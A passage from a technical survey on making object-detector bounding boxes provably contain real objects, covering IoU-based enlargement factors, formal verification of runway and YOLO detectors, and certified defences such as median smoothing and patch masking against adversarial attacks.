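Most 3D detectors for cars produce boxes that follow the car's heading, because these fit much better than axis-aligned boxes. Liao and colleagues describe a box by seven numbers, the last of which is its rotation around the vertical axis. If the prediction and the label have the same heading, one can rotate the coordinate axes to match and apply the theorem as before. If the headings differ, the second step of the proof fails. The intersection is generally not a rectangle with sides parallel to the label's, so the ratio of the areas is no longer the product of a width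 ratio and a height ratio.

The theorem is false when the label can be rotated relative to the prediction. Suppose the predicted box for a bus seen from above is 10 m long and 2 m wide. The label is 10 m long and 2.2 m wide, turned by 2.3 degrees, with its centre 10 cm to the side of the prediction's. The IoU is 0.86, which gives a factor of 1.31. But one corner of the label is 1.40 m from the prediction's long axis, and the enlarged box extends only 1.31 m from that axis, so about 9 cm of the corner sticks out. This happens because a rotated corner tapers to a point, and a tapering piece reaches further than a strip of the same area.

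One remedy is to replace both boxes with the smallest axis-aligned boxes around them and bound the IoU of those. The theorem then applies, and the enlarged box contains the label. However, an axis-aligned box around a bus standing diagonally includes a lot of empty road even before it is enlarged.

### Sharing the enlargement with the planner

If the planner keeps a fixed distance from every box anyway, the post-processor can do less. Let the planner add a buffer of $X$ metres on each side, and let the predicted box correspond to a physical width of $W$ metres. After an enlargement by $k'$ and the addition of the buffers, the total width is $k'W+2X$. Schuster and colleagues require this to be at least $kW$, which gives

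$$k'\ge k-\frac{2X}{W}.$$

The buffer helps least with wide boxes, for which half a metre is a small fraction of the width. To have one factor for all boxes of a class, they therefore insert the greatest width $W_{\max}$ that an object of this class can have. Since the post-processor should never shrink a box, the factor is

$$k'=\max\left(k-\frac{2X}{W_{\max}},\ 1\right).$$

The paper's example uses the largest car that German traffic law allows, which it gives as 2.5 m wide and 7 m long. The car looks widest, at 7.43 m, when its diagonal is perpendicular to the line of sight. With a buffer of 0.5 m, the factor falls from 3 to 2.87. For a car 1.8 m wide with a perfect box, this reduces the total width, including buffers, by 24 cm from 6.4 m. The rule is more useful for narrow objects. If no pedestrian is wider than 1 m, the same buffer reduces the factor from 3 to 2.

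The derivation has a gap. $W_{\max}$ limits the width of a *real* car, but $W$ is the width of the *predicted* box, which can be wider than any car. For a predicted width of 10 m, the enlargement and the buffer together give a factor of 2.97, less than the 3 that the rule is supposed to ensure.

The enlarged box still contains the label, but for a different reason. If the IoU is at least $a$, at most a fraction $1-a$ of the label's width can lie outside the prediction. For a car, that is at most $(1-a)W_{\max}$, or 3.7 m when $a=0.5$. The enlargement alone moves each side of the 10-metre box outward by more than 9 m. In general, if the prediction is at least as wide as $W_{\max}$, the enlargement and the buffer move each side outward by at least $W_{\max}(1-a)/a$, which is never less than $(1-a)W_{\max}$.

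The same observation leads to a better rule. In the worst case of the theorem, the prediction is only $a$ times as wide as the label, so for a real car it is at most $aW_{\max}$ wide. For a wider prediction, the label can still stick out by no more than $(1-a)W_{\max}$, while the enlargement adds more. One can therefore use $aW_{\max}$ in place of $W_{\max}$:

$$k'=\max\left(k-\frac{2X}{aW_{\max}},\ 1\right).$$

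In the example this lowers the factor to 2.73, about twice the reduction. For $a=0.9$, it also lowers the buffer at which the post-processor becomes unnecessary, from the 0.82 m that Schuster and colleagues calculate to $(1-a)W_{\max}$, which is 0.74 m.

Both versions of the rule rest on assumptions. Schuster and colleagues assume that the camera and all objects are on flat ground. The buffer is in metres and the image box in pixels, so the system must also know how far away the object is. And $W_{\max}$ depends on the class, so the rule relies on the detector not confusing a wide object with a narrow one. The original rule has some slack for such errors, which the better rule lacks. With $a=0.5$, the original rule covers real objects up to 14.9 m wide, so it still covers a 12-metre bus that the detector misclassifies as a car.

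More basically, the planner may need its buffer for something else. If the half metre allows for the vehicle not following its path exactly, engineers cannot also count it toward errors in the boxes. In aviation, fail-safe design includes margins for undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, object on this ground to a different technique, in which a system reduces its safety margins when the situation seems less risky. The buffer rule deserves similar caution because it relies on a margin that may have been meant for unforeseen conditions.

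### Comparison with measured factors

To test how pessimistic the worst case is, Schuster and colleagues used YOLOv5s, a small version of a common detector, on images from the driving simulator CARLA. The images, 820 for training and 208 for testing, were taken from a simulated car on autopilot. The labels came from the simulator's record of which pixels belong to which kind of object, with manual corrections. The detector had already been trained on the COCO data set. They trained it further on 738 of the 820 images, kept the other 82 for validation, and left its other settings at their defaults because they weren't looking for the best possible model.

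They then used the method of Cheng and colleagues to measure how much wider each predicted box would have to be to contain its label. For each value of $a$, they included only the predictions with an IoU of at least $a$. The results for cars were as follows.

| $a$ | Worst case by the theorem | Largest measured | Mean measured | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 19.000 | 4.400 | 1.083 | 0.176 |
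| 0.2 | 9.000 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 0.130 |
| 0.3 | 5.667 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 0.130 |
| 0.4 | 4.000 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 0.118 |
| 0.6 | 2.333 | 2.000 | 1.070 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 1.500 | 1.444 | 1.044 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 0.030 |

At $a=0.5$ the average car needed 7.5% more width, while the theorem adds 200%. The largest measured factor, 2.261, is much closer to the bound. The maximum drops to 2.000 at $a=0.6$, so the box that needed 2.261 had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.6. For an IoU just under 0.6, the theorem's worst case is about 2.33. So the near-worst case, a box that stops well short on one side, occurred even in a small and fairly clean data set.

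Safety engineers sometimes set a limit at the mean plus several standard deviations. Here, even a limit six standard deviations above the mean is below the largest training factor for every $a$ in the table except 0.9. At $a=0.5$ that limit is 1.780, while the largest measured factor is ten standard deviations above the mean. Most boxes need almost no enlargement and a few need a lot, so the standard deviation is a poor guide to the extremes. Schuster and colleagues cite Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. If the measured mean and deviation are the true ones, the inequality guarantees that at most 2.78% of boxes, or one in 36, lie beyond six deviations, which is still a considerable share when the objects are pedestrians and cars.

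The most troubling row is $a=0.1$, where the maximum is 4.400. It falls to 2.360 when $a$ rises to 0.2, so some predicted box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2 with its label and needed a factor of 4.4. Another had an IoU between 0.4 and 0.5 and needed a factor of 2.36. Unless these boxes were wrongly matched to neighbouring cars, the premise of an IoU of at least 0.5 was false even on the training images. Tripling the first box would have left part of its car uncovered, by 0.7 times the width of the predicted box.

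All these factors come from training images, so they don't measure how much the boxes on the 208 test images would have had to grow. The simulated scenes are also probably easier than real streets.

### Where the IoU bound can come from

Unlike a measured factor, the derivation by Schuster and colleagues does not assume that new images resemble the training images. However, its premise that the IoU is at least $a$ relies on that assumption if the only evidence for it is that past predictions met this bound. The vehicle cannot check the premise while driving.

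The IoU may not be the right quantity to collect evidence about. Engineers with a labelled test set can triple every box and count how many fail to contain their labels. This tests containment directly, and a box that is too large passes even if its IoU is below 0.5. The theorem is more useful when the evidence already comes as a bound on the IoU, or when engineers want a reasoned margin above the largest factor they have measured. In the CARLA experiment at $a=0.5$, the theorem would raise the factor from 2.261 to 3.

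Fenn and colleagues, who work on aviation safety, point out that the theorem requires an IoU above 0, so it applies only to objects that the detector has found. As $a$ approaches 0, the factor grows without limit. A box drawn where there is no object also has an IoU of 0, and enlarging it by a factor of 3 gives the false obstacle nine times the area. Fenn and colleagues conclude that a system needs other mechanisms against both missed objects and false detections. Schuster and colleagues leave both to future work.

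Three of the four researchers returned to the problem a year later with a statistical method. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (Seferis, Burton and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to limit the error rate of the whole detection task, including missed objects, wrong classes and detection in video. It also examines what happens when the permitted error rate becomes very low. The statistical guarantee needs no fixed IoU bound, but it allows a certain share of failures.

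Ruling out failures altogether requires proving the IoU bound by analysing the detector itself. *COMMIT* (2024), which deals with systems that combine several sensors, gives an algorithm for computing such a bound. Given a known label and upper and lower limits on the predicted box's position and size, the algorithm divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union. The boxes can be rotated, so the bound does not justify the factor $(2-a)/a$ unless the headings agree. The theorem fits better with *VerifIoU*, which bounds the IoU of upright boxes in camera images of a runway.

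## Verifying a runway detector against image changes

Tripling a box is safe only if its IoU with the label is at least 0.5. For a labelled image, engineers can sometimes prove such a bound by calculating which boxes the network could output if the image changed slightly. Much of this work concerns aircraft that use a camera to look for a runway. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) at Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA developed a method called IBP IoU, also known as *VerifIoU*, in *Verification for Object Detection*.

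Cohen and colleagues' detector would be the first stage of a landing system. It draws a box around the runway. A second network then searches a crop of the image around that box for the runway's four corners, which the system uses to estimate the aircraft's position. The second network can't find a corner that the crop leaves out, so containment matters here too, but they chose to verify the IoU.

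Let $\Omega$ be a set of permitted versions of one image, for example all those whose brightness differs from the original by at most a given amount. Write $P(s)$ for the box that the network outputs for version $s$, and $G$ for the label. The detector is stable on this image with threshold $t$ if

$$\min_{s\in\Omega}\ \mathrm{IoU}(P(s),G)\ \ge\ t.$$

Cohen and colleagues use the same label for every version of an image because they assume that the changes do not move the runway. This assumption is reasonable for noise and lighting, but not for a tilted camera.

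A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Even if each value could only go up or down by one step, there would be $2^{196{,}608}$ versions of the image, far too many to test one by one.

### Intervals instead of numbers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that is sure to contain it. A very small network shows how this works. Its input is the brightness $x$ of a single pixel. Each of its two neurons computes a simple sum and replaces a negative result with 0, and the output $z$ is the position of a box's left edge in pixels:

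$$h_1=\max(0,\ 10x-3),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ 10x-2),\qquad z=100+h_2-h_1.$$

Suppose the brightness is 0.3 in the original image and can vary between 0.2 and 0.4. Then $10x-3$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 2. The output is $100+h_2-h_1$, so it is at least $100+0-1=99$ and at most $100+2-0=102$. A few additions are therefore enough to prove that the edge stays within $[99,102]$ for every brightness between 0.2 and 0.4.

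The interval is correct but three times as wide as necessary, since the edge moves only between 100 and 101. IBP combined $h_2=0$, which requires a brightness of 0.2, with $h_1=1$, which requires 0.4, because it does not account for both neurons depending on the same pixel. In a network with many layers, this excess width accumulates.

A tighter method, CROWN, expresses the output in terms of the input and so keeps track of the shared pixel. Where a neuron may or may not be cut off at 0, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. With $y=10x-3$, which runs from −1 to 1, suitable lines are

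$$y\ \le\ \max(0,y)\ \le\ \frac{y+1}{2}.$$

Since $h_2=y+1$, the output is at least $100+(y+1)-\frac{y+1}{2}$, which is never below 100, and at most $100+(y+1)-y=101$. In this example CROWN finds the exact range. In a large network the lines also give a range somewhat wider than the exact one, and CROWN takes more computation than plain intervals. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and straight lines for the final output.

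### From four edges to an IoU

Each of these methods gives one interval for each edge of the predicted box. Suppose the label runs from 100 to 200 both horizontally and vertically. For all permitted versions of the image, the predicted left and top edges lie in $[98,104]$, and the right and bottom edges lie in $[195,203]$. How low can the IoU be?

Cohen and colleagues' baseline passes the intervals through the IoU formula one operation at a time:

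- The predicted box is between 91 and 105 pixels wide and tall, so its area lies between 8,281 and 11,025.
- The intersection with the label is between 91 and 100 pixels wide and tall, so its area lies between 8,281 and 10,000.
- The union is the label's area plus the prediction's minus the intersection, at most $10{,}000+11{,}025-8{,}281=12{,}744$.
- The IoU is therefore at least $8{,}281/12{,}744=0.65$.

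This is the same kind of mistake as in the small network. The calculation pairs the largest predicted box with the smallest intersection, but the largest box covers the entire label.

The better method finds the exact minimum IoU, using the fact that moving any one edge of the predicted box away from the label's corresponding edge never raises the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. If the edge moves outward, the union grows and the intersection does not. If it moves inward, the intersection loses a strip. The union can also shrink when the prediction is taller than the label, but it loses a smaller share of its area than the intersection does.

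The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 combinations to try. Here the worst is the smallest box, from 104 to 195 in both directions, with an IoU of $8{,}281/10{,}000=0.83$. The only special case is when the intervals are so wide that the right edge could reach the left one. The box could then collapse, so the minimum IoU is 0.

### The runway experiment

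For the runway test, Cohen and colleagues took 40 synthetic images from LARD, a data set of landing approaches. All show Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from about 600 metres to 2 kilometres away. They scaled the images to 256 × 256 pixels. Each runway label covers between 70 and 706 pixels, and the largest has roughly the area of a square 27 pixels across.

The network has three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three ordinary layers. It outputs four numbers, the coordinates of one box. Unlike the detectors in the previous sections, it has no list of candidates, confidence threshold or non-maximum suppression. A second, simpler network located handwritten digits on a black background.

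The verification covers three kinds of image change. White noise alters every pixel value independently by up to a given amount. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel value, and a contrast change multiplies them all by the same factor. The table gives the share of runway boxes whose IoU is proven to be at least 0.5 when CROWN computes the intervals for the box edges.

| Change | Size | Each operation separately | Exact minimum |
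|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact minimum makes a large difference only if the edge intervals are narrow. Plain IBP for the network verified no boxes. CROWN-IBP with the exact minimum verified 8.3% of the runway boxes at the smallest noise level in the table and none in the other rows. An unverified box may still be stable, because the intervals may be too wide to prove it.

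The permitted changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so the noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a grey level and the largest brightness change in the table is two grey levels. Brightness is easier to handle because one number describes the change, whereas noise has 196,608 independent values. The sample is also small, and since all the noise and brightness percentages are multiples of 1/36, they seem to have been computed from only 36 of the 40 images.

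The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. At a brightness change of 0.002, the lower bound on the IoU for one distant image fell to 0.34. As with the labels of distant pedestrians, an error of a few pixels matters more when the object looks small. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a separate safety mechanism for such cases, or including the bound in the network's training objective.

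They also compared their limits with those other researchers had proved for a corner-finding network. The runway box was stable in every image up to a noise level of 0.0002, but the corner finder was stable only up to 0.00000001, so the combined system could tolerate only the smaller amount. Even this combination, which they call naive, is optimistic, because a shifted box also shifts the crop, and the corner finder's proof would have to cover every crop that the detector's proof allows.

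Computing the exact minimum takes longer than the baseline, but Cohen and colleagues found that both take negligible time compared with bounding the network.

### Checking containment directly

If the IoU is proven to be at least $a$, enlarging the predicted box about its center by a factor of $(2-a)/a$ guarantees that it contains the real object. In the example with the label from 100 to 200, the exact minimum IoU of 0.83 gives a factor of 1.42. For the smallest predicted box, which is 91 pixels wide, this moves each side outward by about 19 pixels. The baseline's bound of 0.65 would require moving each side 49 pixels.

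Neither is necessary, because the edge intervals already contain the answer. Write $\overline{z}$ for the upper end of an edge's interval and $\underline{z}$ for the lower end. Let $g$ stand for the label's edges. With coordinates that increase to the right and downward, a margin of $m$ pixels makes every possible box contain the label if

$$\overline{z}_{\text{left}}-m\le g_{\text{left}},\qquad \overline{z}_{\text{top}}-m\le g_{\text{top}},$$

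$$\underline{z}_{\text{right}}+m\ge g_{\text{right}},\qquad \underline{z}_{\text{bottom}}+m\ge g_{\text{bottom}}.$$

The left and top edges are at most 104 and the label starts at 100, so they may have to move outward by up to 4 pixels to cover it. The right and bottom edges are at least 195 and the label ends at 200, so they may have to move by up to 5. A margin of 5 pixels on each side is therefore enough, about a quarter of what the IoU route requires. With this margin, the largest box the network could output grows to 115 pixels across, compared with about 149 under the factor of 1.42.

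The IoU loses so much information here because it compresses four edge positions into one number. If we know only that the IoU is 0.83, we have to allow for the entire error being on one side. The intervals rule this out, since no edge can be more than 5 pixels short. If the post-processor must scale the box by a factor instead of adding a fixed margin, the same intervals show that 1.11 is enough. In the worst case, the box runs from 104 to 195, and its half-width of 45.5 pixels must grow by 5 to cover the right edge.

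The direct check is also easier for verification tools. Cohen and colleagues point out that these tools focus on linear properties, and the IoU is not linear. Each of the four inequalities involves a single edge, so an ordinary verifier can prove it without treating the IoU specially. Like IoGT, the check does not penalize boxes for being too large, but the four unused ends of the intervals limit the size of the enlarged box.

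The inequalities contain the label's edges, so the aircraft cannot run this check during a landing. Engineers would have to choose one margin in advance and prove that it is large enough for each image in a labelled collection. The proofs do not cover a runway at another airport, or the same runway under snow. Again, whether the margin works in those cases depends on how well the collection represents real landings.

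### Detectors that propose many boxes

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) also extends verification from image classifiers to detectors. It expresses the IoU as an additional part of the network so that existing verifiers can process it. According to *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), the resulting bounds are loose because the IoU involves minima, maxima and a division. Like Cohen and colleagues, Elboher and colleagues use networks that output the four coordinates of a single box.

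Brückner and colleagues verify detectors closer to those used in practice. Detectors such as SSD and the earlier YOLO versions start from a fixed grid of reference boxes, called anchors. For each anchor, the network predicts a shift, a stretch and a confidence score. This complicates verification in two ways.

The network's intervals now apply to a box's centre and size, not its edges. Suppose the centre lies between 149 and 151 and the width between 98 and 102. The left edge then lies in $[98,102]$ and the right edge in $[198,202]$. Treating the two edges as independent would allow a box from 102 to 198, but that box is only 96 pixels wide, below the minimum of 98. If the vertical intervals are the same and the label runs from 100 to 200 in both directions, the worst IoU comes out as 0.92 when it is really 0.96. Brückner and colleagues avoid this underestimate by keeping the limits on centre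 and size while they search for the worst box, and they prove that checking 169 combinations of edge positions is enough.

A direct containment check would not need this search. The left edge can reach 102 and the right edge can be as low as 198, though not in the same box. Each inequality involves only one edge, so the separate intervals give the correct margin of 2 pixels.

Changing the image can also change which box has the highest score. Brückner and colleagues assume one object per image, so the post-processing only has to select the top-scoring box. If one box's score lies in $[0.5,0.9]$ and another's in $[0.7,0.8]$, either could be the highest. Their program therefore keeps every box that could have the top score and requires all of them to have a sufficient IoU and the right class. For containment, one would likewise check the four inequalities for each of these boxes and use the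 largest margin.

When the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. This can produce either a proof or an image on which the detector fails. In one such image, a small change that left the runway easy to see reduced the IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

Brückner and colleagues tested the method on an SSD detector with 11.3 million parameters and on small YOLOv3 detectors with 8.7 million, all trained on LARD. They replaced one kind of layer with a linear one to make verification faster. For each detector, they chose 50 images that it handled correctly. The table shows how many of these images they could verify for a range of brightness changes, and the average time per image.

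| Brightness change | SSD, 128 × 128 pixels | YOLOv3, 64 × 64 pixels | YOLOv3, 128 × 128 pixels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 45 (405 s) | 50 (10 s) | 50 (108 s) |
| 0.1 | 40 (731 s) | 50 (20 s) | 50 (191 s) |
| 0.3 | 9 (458 s) | 50 (56 s) | 42 (381 s) |
| 0.5 | 0 (222 s) | 47 (90 s) | 40 (593 s) |

The detector provably fails for some permitted change on every unverified image in the table, except for three SSD images at 0.5, on which the program ran out of time. A brightness change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, far more than in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, although the networks and image sizes also differ. The changes tested here, to brightness, contrast and motion blur, are all much simpler to describe than independent noise in every pixel. The larger images made YOLOv3 more accurate but less robust.

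Brückner and colleagues' IoU bounds were more than 50% tighter than those of Cohen and colleagues, and where the bounds were still wide, they removed over 95% of the cases that would otherwise need splitting. But the tighter bounds take longer to compute, and overall speed was similar.

The verification community's annual competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), also includes a reduced YOLOv2. It takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels and outputs 845 boxes. The property to prove is that at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. Brückner and colleagues object that such queries concern particular anchors and classes and leave out the rest of the detection process. For example, proving that some box still predicts a car does not prove that the box contains the car.

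### Full-size YOLO detectors

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a full-size YOLO detector with images of 640 × 640 pixels. The paper therefore offers only a statistical guarantee about random changes to an image, but its method works on unmodified detectors, including non-maximum suppression.

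The method first runs the detector on 30,000 randomly altered copies of the image and records the range over which each output varies. It uses another 5,000 copies to determine how much to widen these ranges so that they cover nearly all altered images. An optimisation program then searches for a box that is safe throughout the estimated ranges. A safe box always has the right class, a high enough score and a high enough IoU with the label, and any box that could suppress it must also have a high enough IoU. So if non-maximum suppression deletes the safe box, an acceptable one replaces it. If the search fails, the method uses 2,000 more copies to help check whether the problematic output can really occur.

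With these 37,000 samples, Liu and colleagues can state with 98% confidence that the object disappears in at most 2% of altered images. An object disappears when no remaining box of the right class reaches the chosen IoU. If that IoU is 0.5 and a post-processor triples every box, at least one box contains the label in all the other images.

The researchers tested the method on more than 520 objects in 100 COCO images, using medium and large versions of four YOLO generations and changes of one or two grey levels per pixel. They then checked the certified detections by altering the images another million times. Between 98.6% and 100% of those detections were robust, depending on the detector and the size of the change.

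The guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every permitted change, because random noise rarely produces the worst case, which an attacker would look for deliberately. A 2% failure limit is also high for a camera. If the noise is new in each frame and the camera takes 25 frames per second, the limit allows one failure every two seconds on average, though the true rate may be far lower.

The IoU bounds are loose as well. For a threshold of 0.5, they differed by 0.42 to 0.53 on average from the lowest IoU that a deliberate attack found. Looser bounds mean the box must be enlarged more to guarantee containment. For example, if the lowest IoU an attack finds is 0.9 but the certified bound is only 0.4, the enlargement factor rises from 1.22 to 4.

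### When the aircraft runs a different program

All these methods analyse a trained network, but the program on board an aircraft can give slightly different results because it may use a less precise number format or add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) ask how large these differences can be before a property established for the trained network no longer holds.

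For detectors, they assume that each coordinate changes by at most $\varepsilon$ and calculate the lowest possible IoU. As with changes to the image, the IoU is lowest when every edge moves away from the label's edge. Suppose the trained network's box runs from 102 to 198 on both axes and the label runs from 100 to 200, which gives an IoU of 0.922. If $\varepsilon$ is half a pixel, the box computed on board could run from 102.5 to 197.5, and the IoU would fall to 0.903.

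Valot and colleagues use this to set an error budget. They recalculate the detector's average precision with the worst-case IoU for several values of $\varepsilon$ and choose the largest value at which the average precision still meets the requirement. Engineers can then test the on-board program by comparing its outputs with the trained network's, without using the labels again.

The correction for containment is simpler. Implementation error can make each side fall short by at most $\varepsilon$ more, so the margin grows by $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, an error of half a pixel raises the margin from 5 pixels to 5.5. The larger margin covers shifts in a given box, but not a change in which box the detector selects. If two candidates have almost the same score, a rounding error can reverse their order and replace the box with a very different one. The score intervals must therefore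 allow for implementation error too.

Valot and colleagues tested two networks for helicopters, not a detector. One network estimates the aircraft's weight, and they calculated a permitted error of 0.008 for it. Code on an embedded processor, using the usual 32-bit format, differed from the trained network by at most 0.0000007 over 4,288 samples. A 16-bit floating-point format also stayed within the limit, with an error of 0.003, but a coarser 16-bit format exceeded it, with an error of 0.02. These maxima come from test data, so $\varepsilon$ remains a measured value, and Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of it to future research.

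## Certified boxes under adversarial attack

Liu and colleagues' guarantee still holds if an object disappears in up to 2% of randomly altered images. An attacker who finds one of those images can use it to make the object disappear every time. An enlargement factor measured on ordinary images does not account for deliberate attacks either.

Many defences only stop known attacks. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) points out that attackers who knew how such defences worked have broken many of them. A certified defence comes with a proof, or certificate, that covers every attack within a stated set, including attacks by someone who knows the defence in detail. Network verification can also provide such proofs, but so far only for small networks or simple changes to the image. The three methods in this section work with full-size detectors because they don't analyse the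 network's internals. They run the network on many altered copies of the input and combine the results.

### The median of many noisy copies

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors. Their attacker may change every pixel, as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most $\varepsilon=0.36$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change a single colour value by 92 of the 255 grey levels, or every value in a 640 × 480 image by about a tenth of a level.

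The defence makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the detector on every copy, and outputs the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies that were likely before the attack remain likely afterwards.

To turn this into a bound, let $f(x)$ be the position of a box's right edge in image $x$, let $G$ be the noise, and let $\sigma$ be its standard deviation. Suppose that the edge lies at or to the left of some position $y$ in a certain share of the noisy copies. An attack $\delta$ can reduce this share the most if the images with $f\le y$ lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, because then the whole shift counts. Only the noise in that one direction matters in this case, so the bound follows from the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

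$$\Pr[f(x+\delta+G)\le y]\ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\Pr[f(x+G)\le y]\big)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big).$$

If $y$ is chosen so that the share before the attack is $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$, the right-hand side becomes $\Phi(0)=0.5$. At least half of the noisy copies of the attacked image therefore have their right edge at or to the left of $y$, so the median right edge is also at or to the left of $y$. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit. The attacked median therefore stays between the $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ percentiles of the unattacked copies.

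Chiang and colleagues used $\sigma=0.25$, so $\varepsilon/\sigma=1.44$ and the two percentiles are 7.5% and 92.5%. Suppose the right edge has its median at pixel 198, its 7.5th percentile at 193 and its 92.5th at 204. No permitted attack can then move the median below 193 or above 204. Because 2,000 copies give only estimates of the percentiles, the method uses slightly wider limits, roughly the 100th and 1,900th sorted values, to be 99.999% sure of each.

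The mean would give a much weaker bound, because a few extreme values can move it a long way. In an image 640 pixels wide, if we know only that the mean position is 320, the corresponding limits are 48 and 592, no matter how closely the noisy copies agree.

### From edge intervals to containment

Like interval bound propagation, median smoothing produces an interval for each edge. Chiang and colleagues also try all 16 combinations of interval ends to find the lowest IoU, and they count a box as certified if this IoU exceeds 0.5. Tripling such a box guarantees containment, but the intervals usually give a much smaller margin. In the example, if the label's right edge is at 200, the predicted right edge can be at most 7 pixels short of it.

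The percentile bound also allows a margin that the vehicle can compute without a label. The original image differs from the attacked one by the same $\delta$ in reverse, so the bound also applies from the attacked image back to the original. The vehicle can take the 7.5th percentile of the left and top edges over noisy copies of the image it receives, and the 92.5th percentile of the right and bottom edges. The resulting box contains the median box that the vehicle would have computed without the attack, though an attacker may be able to make the resulting box very large. The median box can still miss part of the object through ordinary detector error, and engineers can add a separate margin for that.

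This only works if the detector finds the object in nearly all the noisy copies. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, so the method must decide which boxes from different copies belong together. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by class and by cell in a 3 × 3 grid, order them by position within each group, and fill missing places with infinity. If a box is missing from more than about 5% of the copies, its upper limits become infinite and the certificate is lost. One extra box in a group can also shift the others to different places in the order, so that they no longer match across copies.

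The researchers tested the method on 5,000 images from COCO. They had not retrained the detectors, so they first ran each noisy copy through a network that removes noise. The table shows average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Original | Smoothed, no attack | Certified under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
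| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing costs about a third of YOLOv3's average precision before anyone attacks it. Without the denoising network, the smoothed YOLOv3 reached only 9.49%.

The certified figures are low partly because certified precision counts every false box that an attacker could add. For containment, the share of real objects with a certified box matters more. On the first 500 images, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector found only 16.07% of the objects even without an attack. It had a certified box for 13.46% of all objects at $\varepsilon=0.10$ and for 9.10% at $\varepsilon=0.36$, so more than half of the objects it found were certified even against the larger attack.

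The detector may be more robust than the certificate guarantees. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably quite loose. However, the attack used only five noisy samples at a time to estimate how to change the image, and a stronger attack might do more damage.

Running the detector 2,000 times per image is a serious obstacle for a vehicle, which at 25 frames per second would need 50,000 runs every second. *LipSSD* (2026) describes median smoothing as attractive because it covers both box coordinates and classes, but difficult to deploy where delays are critical. *LipSSD* instead limits how much the outputs of parts of the network can change when their inputs change, and leaves the rest of the detector largely unchanged. This improves robustness empirically but does not certify the box.

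### Removing a patch without finding it

A guarantee that limits the total change to 0.36 does not cover the attack that is easiest to carry out on a street, which is sticking a printed pattern on a wall or a car. The pixels inside that patch can take any value, and turning a single black pixel white is already a change of 1.73, nearly five times the limit.

Xiang and colleagues defend against one such patch that makes the detector miss an object. Their method draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal evenly spaced lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the method blanks out each part in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. The detector runs on these copies and the original image.

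If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, and blanking out that side removes the patch. The resulting copy is identical to the one an unattacked image would give, so the attacker can't influence the boxes that the detector finds in it. The defence requires no information about the patch's location or appearance because it processes every copy. A square patch covering 1% of a square image is a tenth as wide as the image and can touch at most 4 of the 30 vertical lines, so at least 26 lines each produce a copy without the patch.

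A clean copy is useful only if enough of the object remains visible. A line drawn between a pedestrian and a patch well to one side of her leaves all of her visible, but if the patch is in the middle of her body, every clean copy hides more than half of her.

### How much of the object the certificate covers

The masked copies produce many boxes for the same object, so Xiang and colleagues remove duplicates. If a box from the original image covers more than 60% of a box from a masked copy, the method drops the masked box. It then groups similar boxes among those left and replaces each group with its union.

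This gives the attacker an opening, since the patch can influence the boxes in the original image. Let $M$ be a good box from a clean copy, $G$ the label, and $B$ the box that displaces $M$. By the rule, $B$ covers more than a share $\tau=0.6$ of $M$. At most $\mathrm{area}(M\setminus G)$ of this overlap lies outside the label, so the rest must lie inside it:

$$\mathrm{IoGT}(B,G)\ >\ \frac{\tau\,\mathrm{area}(M)-\mathrm{area}(M\setminus G)}{\mathrm{area}(G)}.$$

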